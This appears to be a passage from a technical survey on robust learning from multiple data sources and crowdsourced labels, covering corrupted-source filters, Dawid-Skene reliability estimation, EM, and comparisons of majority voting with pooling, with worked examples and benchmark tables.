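The fixed threshold helped only on the largest dataset. It requires near-certainty before the learner rejects a source, so knowing the sources is of little use when each one supplies few examples. The German credit data leave about 160 training examples per source, for which the threshold would be over 80 points by the calculation above. The Adult data leave about 7,800 per source, which lowers the threshold to about 12 points.

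FLEA keeps three sources out of five even if all five are honest, whereas the fixed threshold would normally keep them all. It also trains two classifiers for every pair of sources, or 90 for ten sources and almost a million for 1,000. Iofinova and colleagues leave thousands of sources to future work, but a crowd of labelers can easily be that large. They also tested no attacks designed to evade the filter, so their experiments are weaker evidence than the proof about an attacker who knows the method.

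### Honest sources that differ

The proof for the fixed threshold assumes that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution. Real sources rarely do, because hospitals serve different patients and websites attract different readers. As the data grow, the threshold shrinks towards zero, but the real differences between honest sources remain. If honest sources differ by five points, the threshold for ten sources falls below that difference at about 48,000 examples per source, or somewhat later once the complexity terms are included. With enough data, the filter could reject every honest source.

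FLEA avoids this failure because it only ranks the sources. Its guarantee allows each honest source to differ by up to η from the distribution on which the model will be used, and the error in the measured risk then includes a term proportional to η. More data can't remove that term. Iofinova and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that labels values above 0.5 as positive and a source that uses a cut-off of 0.5 + η instead. A model that learns perfectly from this source is wrong on a fraction η of cases, even without an attack. Attackers can exploit this allowance, because the filter can't exclude a hostile source that is no further from the others than honest sources are from each other. For frequencies, Qiao and Valiant similarly prove a minimum error of 2η + ε/√(2k).

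Larger differences between sources can rule out a single model. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Mingda Qiao for sources that follow the same labelling rule but have different inputs. The proof shows that a learner facing attackers can still find a good model for each honest source, but can't robustly learn one model for all of them.

To test milder differences, Iofinova and colleagues split 2018 US census data by state into 51 sources of up to 10,000 people each, and corrupted 5 to 25 of the sources. The table again gives the lowest accuracy across all scenarios.

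| Corrupted sources out of 51 | Pooled | FLEA | Honest sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.4% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| 15 | 72.9% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| 20 | 71.2% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| 25 | 58.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% |

Pooling lowered accuracy by about one percentage point with five corrupted sources, four points with 20, and about 17 points with 25, when almost half of the sources were corrupt. Fairness declined earlier, so someone who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the damage. On a scale where 100 means that both groups receive positive decisions equally often, the pooled classifier's worst score was 93 with five corrupted sources and 80 with 15, while FLEA stayed above 99 in both cases.

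These sources came from one national survey with the same questions everywhere, so the honest ones differed much less than hospital records from several countries might.

### Doing without an honest majority

If most sources are hostile, comparing sources with one another will favor the hostile ones. A small dataset that the learner already trusts can solve this problem, because the learner can then judge each source only by how closely it resembles that dataset. Konstantinov and Lampert developed this approach a year before the guarantee for untrusted sources appeared.

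Their method gives each source a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. Let dᵢ be the discrepancy between source i and the trusted reference set, and mᵢ the number of examples from that source. The learner chooses non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σᵢ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

The first term favors sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favors spreading the weight over as much data as possible. If λ is very large, each source's weight is proportional to its number of examples, which is equivalent to pooling. If λ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the source most like the reference set. The learner picks λ by testing different values on the trusted data.

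One experiment involved no corruption. The task was to tell positive reviews of one Amazon product from negative ones, using reviews of 957 products. The learner had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. Averaged over all products, its error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for pooling all the reviews. Pooling the more than 95,000 extra reviews was worse than ignoring them because people write differently about different products.

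To test corrupted data, Konstantinov and Lampert divided 37,322 animal photographs into a trusted set of 500, 59 sources of 500 each, and a test set. The task was to decide whether the animal had a given attribute, such as being black. They damaged some of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. The 85 attributes and six kinds of damage gave 510 combinations for each number of damaged sources, and they ran each combination 100 times. The table counts the combinations in which the weighted learner was clearly better, meaning that its average error was lower by more than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

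| Damaged sources out of 59 | Clearly better than pooling | Clearly better than the trusted set alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 of 510 | 505 of 510 |
| 30 | 370 of 510 | 487 of 510 |
| 50 | 468 of 510 | 442 of 510 |
| 59 | 484 of 510 | 0 of 510 |

The weighted learner was never clearly worse than either alternative. Even when 50 of the 59 sources were damaged, it made good use of the other nine, whereas methods that rely on an honest majority have no guarantee in that case. When only ten sources were damaged, though, pooling did about as well in 395 of the 510 combinations, because the undamaged data outweighed the rest.

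These tests damaged the data according to fixed rules, and the theory behind the weights assumes that each source draws its examples at random from some distribution, even if it is the wrong one. The theory doesn't cover an attacker who picks individual examples after seeing everyone's data. The size of the trusted set also limits how precisely the learner can judge a source. With 100 trusted reviews, a measured error of 30% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so the learner can't reliably detect a smaller difference. Konstantinov and Lampert leave open how large the trusted set should be.

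## Estimating how reliable each labeler is

When several labelers answer the same questions, a learner can compare their answers item by item instead of comparing whole datasets. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their model is still in use; *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026), for example, fits it to votes from computer programs.

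### A hidden truth behind the labels

In the Dawid-Skene model, every item has one true label, which the learner can't see. Each labeler has a fixed confusion matrix, so the chance that they give a certain answer depends only on the item's true class. Given that class, labelers err independently. If A mislabels a photograph of a cat, B is no more likely to mislabel it too. Suppose that class k has a share qₖ of the items, and that labeler j answers l with probability Pⱼ(l | k) when the truth is k. The probability of all the labels on one item is then

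Σₖ qₖ Πⱼ Pⱼ(lⱼ | k)

Fitting the model means finding the class shares and confusion matrices that make the observed labels most probable.

With K classes, each matrix has K(K − 1) free parameters, or 90 for ten classes. Li and Yu (2014) warn in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that having this many parameters often leads to overfitting on small datasets, and they describe two simpler models. The first gives each labeler a separate accuracy for each class and spreads their errors evenly over the wrong classes, which takes ten parameters for ten classes. The second gives each labeler a single accuracy p. Most of the examples below use the second model with yes-or-no labels.

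It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing one correct answer. The information comes from how often labelers agree. Two labelers agree on a yes-or-no item when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose that A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64 for A, so A's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. (The square root could also be negative, which causes a problem discussed below.)

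Two labelers are not enough to estimate how accurate each one is, because they provide only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes the same point about doctors, whose error rates may differ between sick and healthy patients. These rates can be estimated when three or more fallible but independent doctors assess the same patients, as three radiologists do in the paper's example.

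### How much each vote should count

Suppose for now that the learner knows every labeler's accuracy and that yes and no are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the true answer is yes are a product with one factor per labeler. A labeler with accuracy p who answers yes contributes p/(1 − p), and one who answers no contributes (1 − p)/p. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote:

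ln(odds of yes) = Σ over yes votes of wⱼ − Σ over no votes of wⱼ, where wⱼ = ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ))

If the total is positive, yes is the more probable answer. No other rule makes fewer errors on average, as long as the accuracies are right and the labelers err independently. If the classes are unbalanced, the learner adds the logarithm of the prior odds of yes to the total.

| Accuracy p | Weight ln(p/(1 − p)) |
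|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |

One labeler with an accuracy of 0.9 outvotes four with an accuracy of 0.6, whose weights add up to 1.62. The margin is small, so the single labeler is right in about 64% of such disputes. Six labelers with an accuracy of 0.6 would outvote it, with a total weight of 2.43.

A labeler who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A liar who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no" as strongly as a "no" from a labeler who is right 90% of the time. A shrewder attacker would answer most items correctly to get a positive weight.

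With a full confusion matrix, the weight also depends on the answer. The earlier labeler answers yes with probability 0.8 when the truth is yes, and no with probability 0.7 when the truth is no. Their yes has weight ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98, and their no has weight ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25. The no has more weight because this labeler says no to a true yes less often (0.2) than they say yes to a true no (0.3).

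Weights matter most when a few good labelers work among many poor ones. If ten of 100 labelers are experts who are always right and the other 90 toss coins, the majority is wrong on about 15% of items. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) shows that as such a crowd grows, majority vote ends up no better than guessing if the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the number of labelers. Given enough items, the Dawid-Skene method's error still falls exponentially with the number of experts. The paper also shows that majority vote can be more accurate than Dawid-Skene when the method's model of the labelers is wrong.

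### Learning the weights from the labels

In practice, the learner needs the true labels to estimate each labeler's accuracy, and needs those accuracies to infer the true labels. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at the labels, then alternates between estimating the accuracies and updating the labels.

Suppose that five labelers each sort ten photographs into cats and dogs.

| Photographs | Voted with the majority | Voted against it |
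|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A, B, D, E | C |
| 4 to 6 | A, B, C, E | D |
| 7 to 9 | A, B, C, D | E |
| 10 | C, D, E | A, B |

The learner first treats the majority's answers as true. In the maximisation step, it estimates each labeler's accuracy against them. A and B match the majority on nine out of ten photographs, so their estimated accuracy is 0.9. C, D and E each match it on seven, so theirs is 0.7.

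In the expectation step, the learner uses these accuracies to recompute the probability of each label. A and B each have a weight of 2.20, and the others each have 0.85. On photograph 10, A and B now have a total weight of 4.39 against 2.54 for the others, so the probability that A and B are right is 86%. On each of the other nine photographs, the majority's answer has a probability of 99.5%.

In the second round, the labelers earn points based on these probabilities instead of fixed answers. A gets 0.995 of a point for each of the first nine photographs and 0.86 for the tenth, for a total of 9.82 out of ten. C gets almost nothing for each of the first three photographs, almost a full point for each of photographs 4 to 9, and 0.14 for the tenth, for a total of 6.12.

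| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A and B | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy of C, D and E | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Probability that A and B are right about photograph 10 | 86% | 99.9% |

After further rounds, the estimated reliability is 1 for A and B and 0.6 for the other three. The learner has overturned a three-to-two vote because A and B agreed with each other and with most of the other labelers on every other item.

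An estimated accuracy of exactly 1 is suspicious when it comes from only ten photographs. It gives A infinite weight, so no number of other labelers could outvote A. Gao and Zhou point out that an estimate that reaches 0 or 1 stays there in all later rounds. They prevent this by keeping every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1. Another remedy is to add a few imaginary answers to each labeler's record. With one right and one wrong answer added, A would score 11 out of 12, or 0.92.

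Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", although from some starting points it may not reach the best solution. Li and Yu propose a simpler scheme that alternates between weighted voting and updating the weights. In their tests, it was at least as accurate as the leading methods and about 100 times faster.

Gao and Zhou prove that, with enough data, their version of EM estimates labelers' accuracies about as precisely as grading them against the true labels would. For a labeler with an accuracy of 0.8 and 1,000 labels, that means a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. But their proof requires that every labeler label every item and that the number of items exceed the square of the number of labelers. Few crowdsourcing projects come close to meeting these conditions. For a labeler with the same accuracy but only five labels, the standard error would be about 18 points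 even when graded against the true labels.

### The mirror-image solution

The labels on the photographs have a second explanation that fits equally well. If we swap every true label, so that each cat becomes a dog and each dog a cat, and replace every accuracy p with 1 − p, every set of labels is exactly as probable as before. For example, a labeler with accuracy p says "cat" about a real cat with probability p. After the swap, the animal is a dog and the labeler's accuracy is 1 − p, so they wrongly say "cat" with probability p. More labels of the same kind therefore can't decide between the two explanations.

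| | First solution | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy of C, D and E | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average accuracy | 0.76 | 0.24 |

With full confusion matrices and more than two classes, any renaming of the classes works, so three classes have six equivalent solutions.

The learner therefore needs an assumption from outside the labels. Gao and Zhou choose the solution in which the average accuracy is above one half, and their guarantee requires the true average to exceed one half by a small margin. Starting EM from the majority vote implicitly relies on a similar assumption. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) start this way in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*. They consider a flipped solution likely only if more than half the labels are wrong, and they regard such data as uninformative. That is reasonable if the labelers are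 careless but not if they are lying, because the learner could reverse liars' answers.

Average accuracy can fall below one half even when most labelers are honest, because honest labelers make mistakes too. If a share α of the labelers always lie and the rest have accuracy p, the average is (1 − α)p. With p = 0.8, it falls below one half once α exceeds 37.5%. If 40 of 100 labelers always lie and the other 60 have accuracy 0.8, the average is 0.48, and a majority vote is wrong on about three quarters of the items. EM gets nearly every label wrong in this case, because it separates the two groups almost perfectly but takes the liars for the reliable group.

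A few test items that an expert has already labelled can show which of the two solutions is correct, without any assumption about how many labelers are honest. The project mixes these items in with the rest and checks which solution better matches the expert's labels. If the correct solution is right on 95% of items, a project using five test items will choose the wrong one only about once in 1,000 times.

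Grading each labeler by test items alone takes many test items. With 20 items per labeler, an accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of nine percentage points, and a project with 100 labelers has to pay for 2,000 answers it already knew. It is cheaper to estimate accuracies from how often labelers agree, and to use a few test items to check whether the labelers who agree are mostly right or mostly wrong. Both methods require that labelers can't recognise the test items, since an attacker who spots them can answer those correctly and lie on the rest.

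### When each item has only one label

If an item has a single label, that label is also its majority vote. Every labeler then matches the majority on every item, and EM gives everyone an accuracy of 1. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, solve this problem by comparing labelers with a classifier. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the labels as they are.
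2. Compare each labeler's labels with the classifier's predictions on the same items, and fill in that labeler's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrix to work out how probable each true class is, given the label.
4. Train the classifier again, weighting the loss for each possible class by its probability.

The classifier can be treated as another labeler that has labeled every item. If it is right on 90% of yes-or-no items and its errors are unrelated to the labelers' errors, the agreement formula applies. The classifier then agrees with a labeler of accuracy 0.9 on 82% of items, with one who guesses at random on 50%, and with one who usually lies, with accuracy 0.1, on 18%. As estimates of accuracy, these agreement rates are closer to one half than the true values, but they rank the labelers correctly.

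The last step changes how much each label counts in training. With balanced classes and a loss that counts mistakes, a label z from someone with accuracy p contributes

p · 1{h(x) ≠ z} + (1 − p) · 1{h(x) = z} = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · 1{h(x) ≠ z}

The first term is the same for every model, so the label effectively has a weight of 2p − 1. The weight is 0.8 for a labeler with an accuracy of 0.9, 0.2 for one with an accuracy of 0.6, zero for a guesser and −0.8 for the liar. Pooling would give each label a weight of 1.

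The method depends on a classifier that learns the general pattern without memorising individual labels. A network that has memorised its training set agrees with every labeler, so they all look perfect again. In their proof, Khetan and colleagues avoid this by using fresh data for each step. They also assume the project assigns labelers at random. Otherwise, attackers who supply most of the labels on one kind of item could make honest labelers look wrong.

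The proof also requires about 48,000 labels from each labeler, assuming 100 labelers and 95% confidence. The experiments needed far fewer. In one, 100 simulated labelers divided up the 50,000 training images in the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, so each image got one label and each labeler supplied about 500. Some labelers were always right and the rest guessed. The resulting classifier was nearly as accurate as one trained with the labelers' true confusion matrices.

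Estimating reliability from single labels also affects how a project should spend its labeling budget. The theoretical bound favors one label per item when labelers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, one label per image was still the best use of a fixed budget when only a fifth of the labelers were reliable, so that about 28% of all labels were correct. Standard EM did better with five labels per image on a fifth as many images, because it needs multiple labels per image to distinguish reliable labelers from unreliable ones.

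Modelling the labelers helped less when the labelers were real. Khetan and colleagues used the original labels of MS-COCO, a set of photographs in which about nine labelers per image had marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. They scored each classifier by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Training on majority votes gave 0.433, standard EM 0.447 and their own method 0.451, while training on the dataset's final, corrected labels gave 0.512. Their method thus closed less than a quarter of the gap between majority votes and corrected labels.

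### Confusion matrices inside neural networks

A neural network can learn the classifier and the confusion matrices together. In the Crowd Layer, which Rodrigues and Pereira introduced in 2018, the network first predicts the probability of each true class k for an item x. An extra layer then converts this into a prediction of what labeler j will answer:

P(j answers l | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) · Pⱼ(l | k)

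Training compares this prediction with the label that j gave. Suppose the network gives a 90% probability that a photograph shows a cat rather than a dog, and j is right only 10% of the time. The predicted probability that j says "cat" is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If j says "dog", which had a predicted probability of 0.82, the prediction was nearly correct, so the label does little to change the network's estimate that the photograph shows a cat.

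Much of the later work aims to reduce the number of values to estimate per labeler. CoNAL (2021) separates confusions that everyone shares from those of individual labelers. *Understanding the Essence* (2025) describes each labeler using a few prototype matrices that all labelers share. Letting each labeler's matrix vary by item is more realistic but requires more data. In *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025), fixed matrices worked better than item-dependent ones when labels were scarce.

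Wullschleger and colleagues model the items as well as the labelers, an idea from the theory of school tests. In their simplest version, each item has one parameter, its difficulty β, and a labeler with ability θ labels it correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). The log-odds weight of the labeler's vote is θ − β, so it shrinks on hard items. Fuller versions also estimate how sharply each item separates able labelers from weak ones, and how often someone with very little ability would guess the right answer. The paper compares several such models with majority vote and Dawid-Skene on six datasets with known true labels. The table gives the F1 score of the inferred labels, and its last column is for a model that combines item difficulty with confusion matrices.

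| Dataset | Labelers | Labels per item | Standard deviation of labelers' accuracy | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | With item difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 44 | 4.2 | 24 points | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.786 |
| Film reviews | 203 | 5.6 | 17 points | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| Lookalike animals | 20 | 5.0 | 15 points | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Textual entailment | 164 | 10 | 12 points | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
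| CIFAR-10N | 747 | 3 | 6 points | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,571 | 51 | 6 points | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Modelling each labeler's reliability helped most where labelers varied most in accuracy. On the two CIFAR datasets, where most labelers were about equally good, Dawid-Skene did no better than majority vote, and sometimes slightly worse. Adding item difficulty to Dawid-Skene helped little on any of the six datasets.

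Better labels do not always produce a much better classifier. The next table gives the F1 scores of classifiers that Wullschleger and colleagues trained on the same data. "Vote shares" means training on the proportion of votes for each class instead of only the winning class, without needing to know who gave each label. AnnotMix, a method from 2024, models each labeler and trains on blends of two examples.

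| Dataset | Majority vote | Vote shares | Dawid-Skene | Crowd Layer | AnnotMix | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.677 | 0.649 | 0.695 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.695 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.697 |
| Lookalike animals | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.819 | 0.708 | 0.814 | 0.909 |
| Textual entailment | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.680 | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.677 |
| CIFAR-10N | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
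| CIFAR-10H | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 0.837 | 0.918 | 0.889 |

AnnotMix beat majority vote on all six datasets, but knowing who gave each label can't explain the whole gain. On three datasets it also beat a classifier trained on the true labels, so something besides correcting errors must have helped, perhaps the blending. Vote shares, which don't use labeler identities, beat majority vote on five of the six. The Crowd Layer was erratic and scored nine points below majority vote on the lookalike animals. Wullschleger and colleagues did not tune the methods' settings for each dataset, and they caution that tuning can change such results substantially.

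They also tested how well the methods infer labels when some labelers are useless. On the lookalike animals, they replaced all the labels from up to half of the 20 labelers with random ones. All the methods coped with a few random labelers, and the advantage over majority vote grew as more were added. Dawid-Skene did better than the item-difficulty models with few random labelers and worse with many. They call these labelers adversarial, but random labels are the easiest kind of bad labels to discount, because they match other labelers' answers no more often than chance.

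## When pooling or plain voting is the better choice

Pooling and plain voting ignore who gave each label, so they can't mistakenly give an unreliable labeler extra weight. When nobody is attacking, this advantage can outweigh anything gained by estimating reliability, especially if the labelers are about equally good or have given only a few labels each.

### Weights from ten labels

An accuracy of 0.8 measured on ten labels has a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.013 on 1,000 labels. A labeler who is right 80% of the time will get all ten right about one time in nine, and seven or fewer right about one time in three. Log-odds weights magnify these sampling errors because they rise steeply as the estimated accuracy approaches 1.

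Suppose three labelers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items. A majority vote among them is wrong on 10.4% of items, and no other weights can do better because the three are equally good. Now suppose the learner estimates their accuracies from ten test items each, adding one imaginary right and one imaginary wrong answer to each record as before. If the labelers get ten, eight and seven right, their weights are 2.40, 1.10 and 0.69. The first labeler then outvotes the other two, so the error rises to 20%. Across all possible test results, one labeler decides alone about 40% of the time, and the weighted vote is wrong on about 14% of items on average.

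Weighting can improve on plain voting when the labelers differ in accuracy. If their accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the best rule is to follow only the first labeler, which gives an error of 10%. But if the learner estimates these accuracies from ten test items per labeler, it follows the wrong labeler often enough to lose nearly all of the improvement.

| True accuracies | Majority vote | Weights from 10 labels each | Weights from 1,000 labels each |
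|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 10.4% wrong | about 14% | 10.4% |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 13.2% wrong | about 13% | 10.0% |

Many labelers in real projects supply closer to ten labels than 1,000. In all five datasets that Zheng and colleagues examined, most labelers answered few items and a handful answered a great many. The textual entailment data used by Wullschleger and colleagues have an average of 34 labels per labeler. With that many labels, a labeler's measured accuracy typically has a standard error of about six percentage points. The measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points across labelers, so a good part of the apparent difference between them may be due to chance. Recruiting more labelers doesn't help, just as adding sources doesn't help when each supplies little data.

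A labeler-aware learner can reduce the effect of unreliable accuracy estimates by pulling each one towards the crowd's average. Suppose it adds 30 imaginary answers to each labeler's record, 80% of them right. A labeler with ten out of ten then has an estimated accuracy of 0.85, and one with six out of ten has 0.75. Their weights are 1.73 and 1.10, so one labeler can almost never outvote two others, and the weighted vote gives practically the same answers as a majority vote. The item-difficulty models of Wullschleger and colleagues include a similar correction and estimate from the data how much labelers typically differ. However, the correction means that a better labeler needs a longer record to gain much extra weight. In the second crowd above, ten test items would no longer be enough for the best labeler to outvote the others.

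### Experts in one kind of item

More labels don't help if the learner's model of the labelers is wrong. Gao and Zhou show this by contrasting two crowds.

The first is the crowd described earlier, with a few experts among many labelers who guess. Dawid-Skene does better there. If ten labelers out of 10,000 are always right and the rest pick one of two labels at random, a majority vote is wrong on about 46% of items.

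In the second crowd, half the labelers are experts in a common type of item and half in a rare type. They are right 80% of the time on their own type and guess on the other. Suppose that 100 of these labelers answer a yes-or-no question about each of 9,900 birds and 100 insects. The bird experts are right on 79.7% of all items and the insect experts on 50.3%. If the learner estimates one accuracy per labeler, it gives the bird experts a weight of 1.37 and the insect experts a weight of 0.01. The bird experts' guesses therefore decide the answers for insects.

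| | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene, one accuracy per labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on 9,900 birds | about 6 | almost none |
| Wrong answers on 100 insects | almost none | about 50 |

Majority vote does well because the guesses roughly cancel out, so the experts on each type decide the answer. Gao and Zhou prove that majority vote's error in such a crowd is, with high probability, at most e^(−n/25) for n labelers. They also prove that Dawid-Skene's error is at least 1/(8√m) with probability at least 0.3 when about √m of the m items are of the rare type. Adding labelers doesn't lower that bound as long as there are still far more items than labelers.

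Dawid-Skene still gets 99.5% of items right in the example, so someone who checks only overall accuracy would hardly notice that the insect labels are no better than chance. A full confusion matrix wouldn't help, because a labeler's errors depend on the type of item, not its true answer. If the project team knows which items are insects, it can estimate reliability separately for each type. Otherwise the learner also has to infer each labeler's specialty, and Gao and Zhou leave open whether any method that does this has a guarantee.

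Pooling has the same advantage when each item has only one label. If the project assigns items at random, about 65% of the insect labels are right, and a classifier can learn from enough of them. A learner that weights each label by 2p − 1 discards nearly all the useful labels, because it gives the insect experts' labels a weight of 0.006 and the bird experts' guesses about insects a weight of 0.59.

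### Vote first, or train on every label

When an item has several labels, a project that doesn't model its labelers can aggregate the labels by majority vote or pool them, keeping each one as a separate training example. *To Aggregate or Not?*, by Wei and colleagues, compares these options. Neither requires knowing who gave each label, so the comparison can't show whether labeler-aware learning would do better than both.

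With two labels per item, voting achieves nothing. The labels either agree or tie, and if each is wrong with probability e and a coin settles ties, the vote is wrong with probability

e² + ½ · 2e(1 − e) = e

The same thing happens with real labels for photographs of lookalike animals, as Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) report in *crowd-hpo*. With two randomly chosen labels per photograph, 32.8% of the labels were wrong before voting and 33.2% after it. With all five labels, voting lowered the error rate from 32.7% to 19.3%.

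With three or more labels there is a trade-off, because voting removes errors but turns K labels into one. Wei and colleagues compare upper bounds on the excess risk of the two approaches. The bound for training on every label is lower if and only if

α_K / (1 − 1/√η_K) ≤ √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

Here α_K is how much voting lowers the label error rate, N is the number of items, and δ is the probability that the bounds fail. The factor η_K, which is at least 1, measures how many times more data the K labels are worth than a single label.

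From this, Wei and colleagues conclude that training on every label is better when the error rate is high or the labelers are few. The formula gives only limited support for the claim about few labelers. At 95% confidence, η_K stays at 1 until each item has about 27 labels, so extra labels don't improve the bound below that number. In that range, the bound can favor separate labels only if voting makes the labels worse, which happens on yes-or-no items when labelers are wrong more than half the time. The bounds may also be far from the actual errors, so the case for keeping every label rests mainly on the experiments.

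The first experiments used simulated errors on small public datasets. Training on every label separately was consistently better on two datasets with six and ten classes. Voting tended to win on two datasets with yes-or-no labels, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its stronger effect when there are only two possible answers. On the German credit data, with nine labels per item and 20% of them wrong, voting was 71.5% accurate and separate labels 66.0%. About 70% of the cases belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be about 70% accurate. In simulations on the CIFAR-10 images, the advantage shifted from separate labels to voting as errors became rarer or labels more plentiful.

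Wei and colleagues also used real labels. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers they trained with the standard loss function. The EM column is for an aggregation method that estimates a weight for each label, much as Dawid-Skene does.

| Dataset | Labels per image | Labels wrong | Majority vote | EM | Every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 3 | about 18% | 89.52% | 89.19% | 89.77% |
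| CIFAR-10H | 49 | under 10% | 81.66% | 81.68% | 80.81% |

On CIFAR-10N, the difference between majority vote and separate labels could easily be due to chance. Its p-value across the paper's three loss functions is 0.71, so differences at least this large would appear about 71% of the time if the two approaches were equally good. The paper still ranks separate labels first because it treats p-values above 0.05 as evidence of a difference, which reverses the usual rule. On CIFAR-10H, voting has a statistically significant advantage, with a p-value of 0.03 for fewer than 15 labels per image and below 0.001 for 15 or more.

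Even that result may depend on when training stops. Wei and colleagues reported each classifier's best test accuracy at any point in training, which can leave out a later drop in accuracy if the network memorises wrong labels.

### How much reliability models gained in practice

Zheng and colleagues' 2017 benchmark tests how well 17 methods recover the correct labels. Its datasets come from real crowds with no known attackers. The table's last column gives the lowest score of any method that models labelers.

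| Dataset | Labels per item | Labelers | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Worst labeler model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching products | 3 | 176 | 89.66% | 93.66% | 64.64% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 20 | 85 | 93.31% | 96.00% | 93.80% |
| Relevance of documents | 4.9 | 766 | 54.19% | 61.30% | 45.32% |
| Adult content of websites | 8.4 | 825 | 36.04% | 36.05% | 35.34% |

Dawid-Skene beat majority vote by three to seven points on three datasets and tied on the fourth. Other labeler models were less dependable. Five of the 13 fell below majority vote on the product data, and three of nine did on document relevance. The worst method on document relevance, CATD, gives extra weight to labelers who supplied many labels, on the grounds that their records are more certain. In a fifth dataset, where labelers scored the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, the plain average had a typical error of 12.0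 points, compared with 12.2 to 16.4 for the three methods that weight labelers.

The gain on the product data came largely from modelling which kinds of errors labelers made. Labelers easily recognized that two products were different but often missed matches, and only about 12% of the pairs matched. Dawid-Skene's confusion matrices can represent this bias, and they raised the F1 score for finding matches from 59% to 72%. Methods with a single accuracy per labeler reached 66% at most. Since most labelers had the same bias, one confusion matrix for the whole crowd might have achieved part of this gain without tracking who gave each label.

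Dawid-Skene took at most 11 seconds, so computing time is no reason to avoid it. GLAD, a method that also estimates each item's difficulty, took 97 minutes on document relevance and scored slightly below majority vote, which took half a second. Test questions with known answers didn't reliably help. For the tweets, each labeler first answered 20 of them, and using the results to initialize Dawid-Skene lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Every tweet had 20 labels, which already showed who was reliable. Zheng and colleagues recommend majority vote when a project has more than about 20 labels per item and wants something simple, and Dawid-Skene when it wants very good results with little extra computation.

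Their benchmark evaluates only the recovered labels, not classifiers trained on them. Results were less favorable to voting in a newer benchmark, where Herde and colleagues compared 13 ways of training a classifier on 35 variants of five crowd-labeled datasets. Training on majority votes consistently ranked last, however they chose the methods' settings. In ten of the variants, each item has only one label, so majority voting is equivalent to pooling there.

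The benchmark's case against pooling is weaker than this ranking suggests, for two reasons. First, in 15 of the 35 variants, Herde and colleagues deliberately kept the worst labels for each item, which left up to 87% of labels wrong. These variants are harsher than the conditions in most projects without attackers. Second, some of the competing methods do more than model labelers. AnnotMix, one of the best, also blends training examples. Tuning also changed the order among the labeler models. On one dataset of news articles, the Crowd Layer dropped from first with default settings to fifth after tuning.

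Wullschleger and colleagues, who kept all the labels and didn't tune the settings, also measured calibration, meaning whether predictions given a probability of 80%, for example, are right about 80% of the time. No method significantly beat majority vote on both F1 and calibration. AnnotMix had the best F1 overall but was poorly calibrated, which is a drawback if a hospital uses the predicted probabilities to decide which scans a doctor should check.

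Some projects now use language models as labelers. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a protocol that labels text with eleven language models and combines their labels by majority vote. It cites earlier studies in which voting beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly accurate labelers, because the more complex methods fitted noise.

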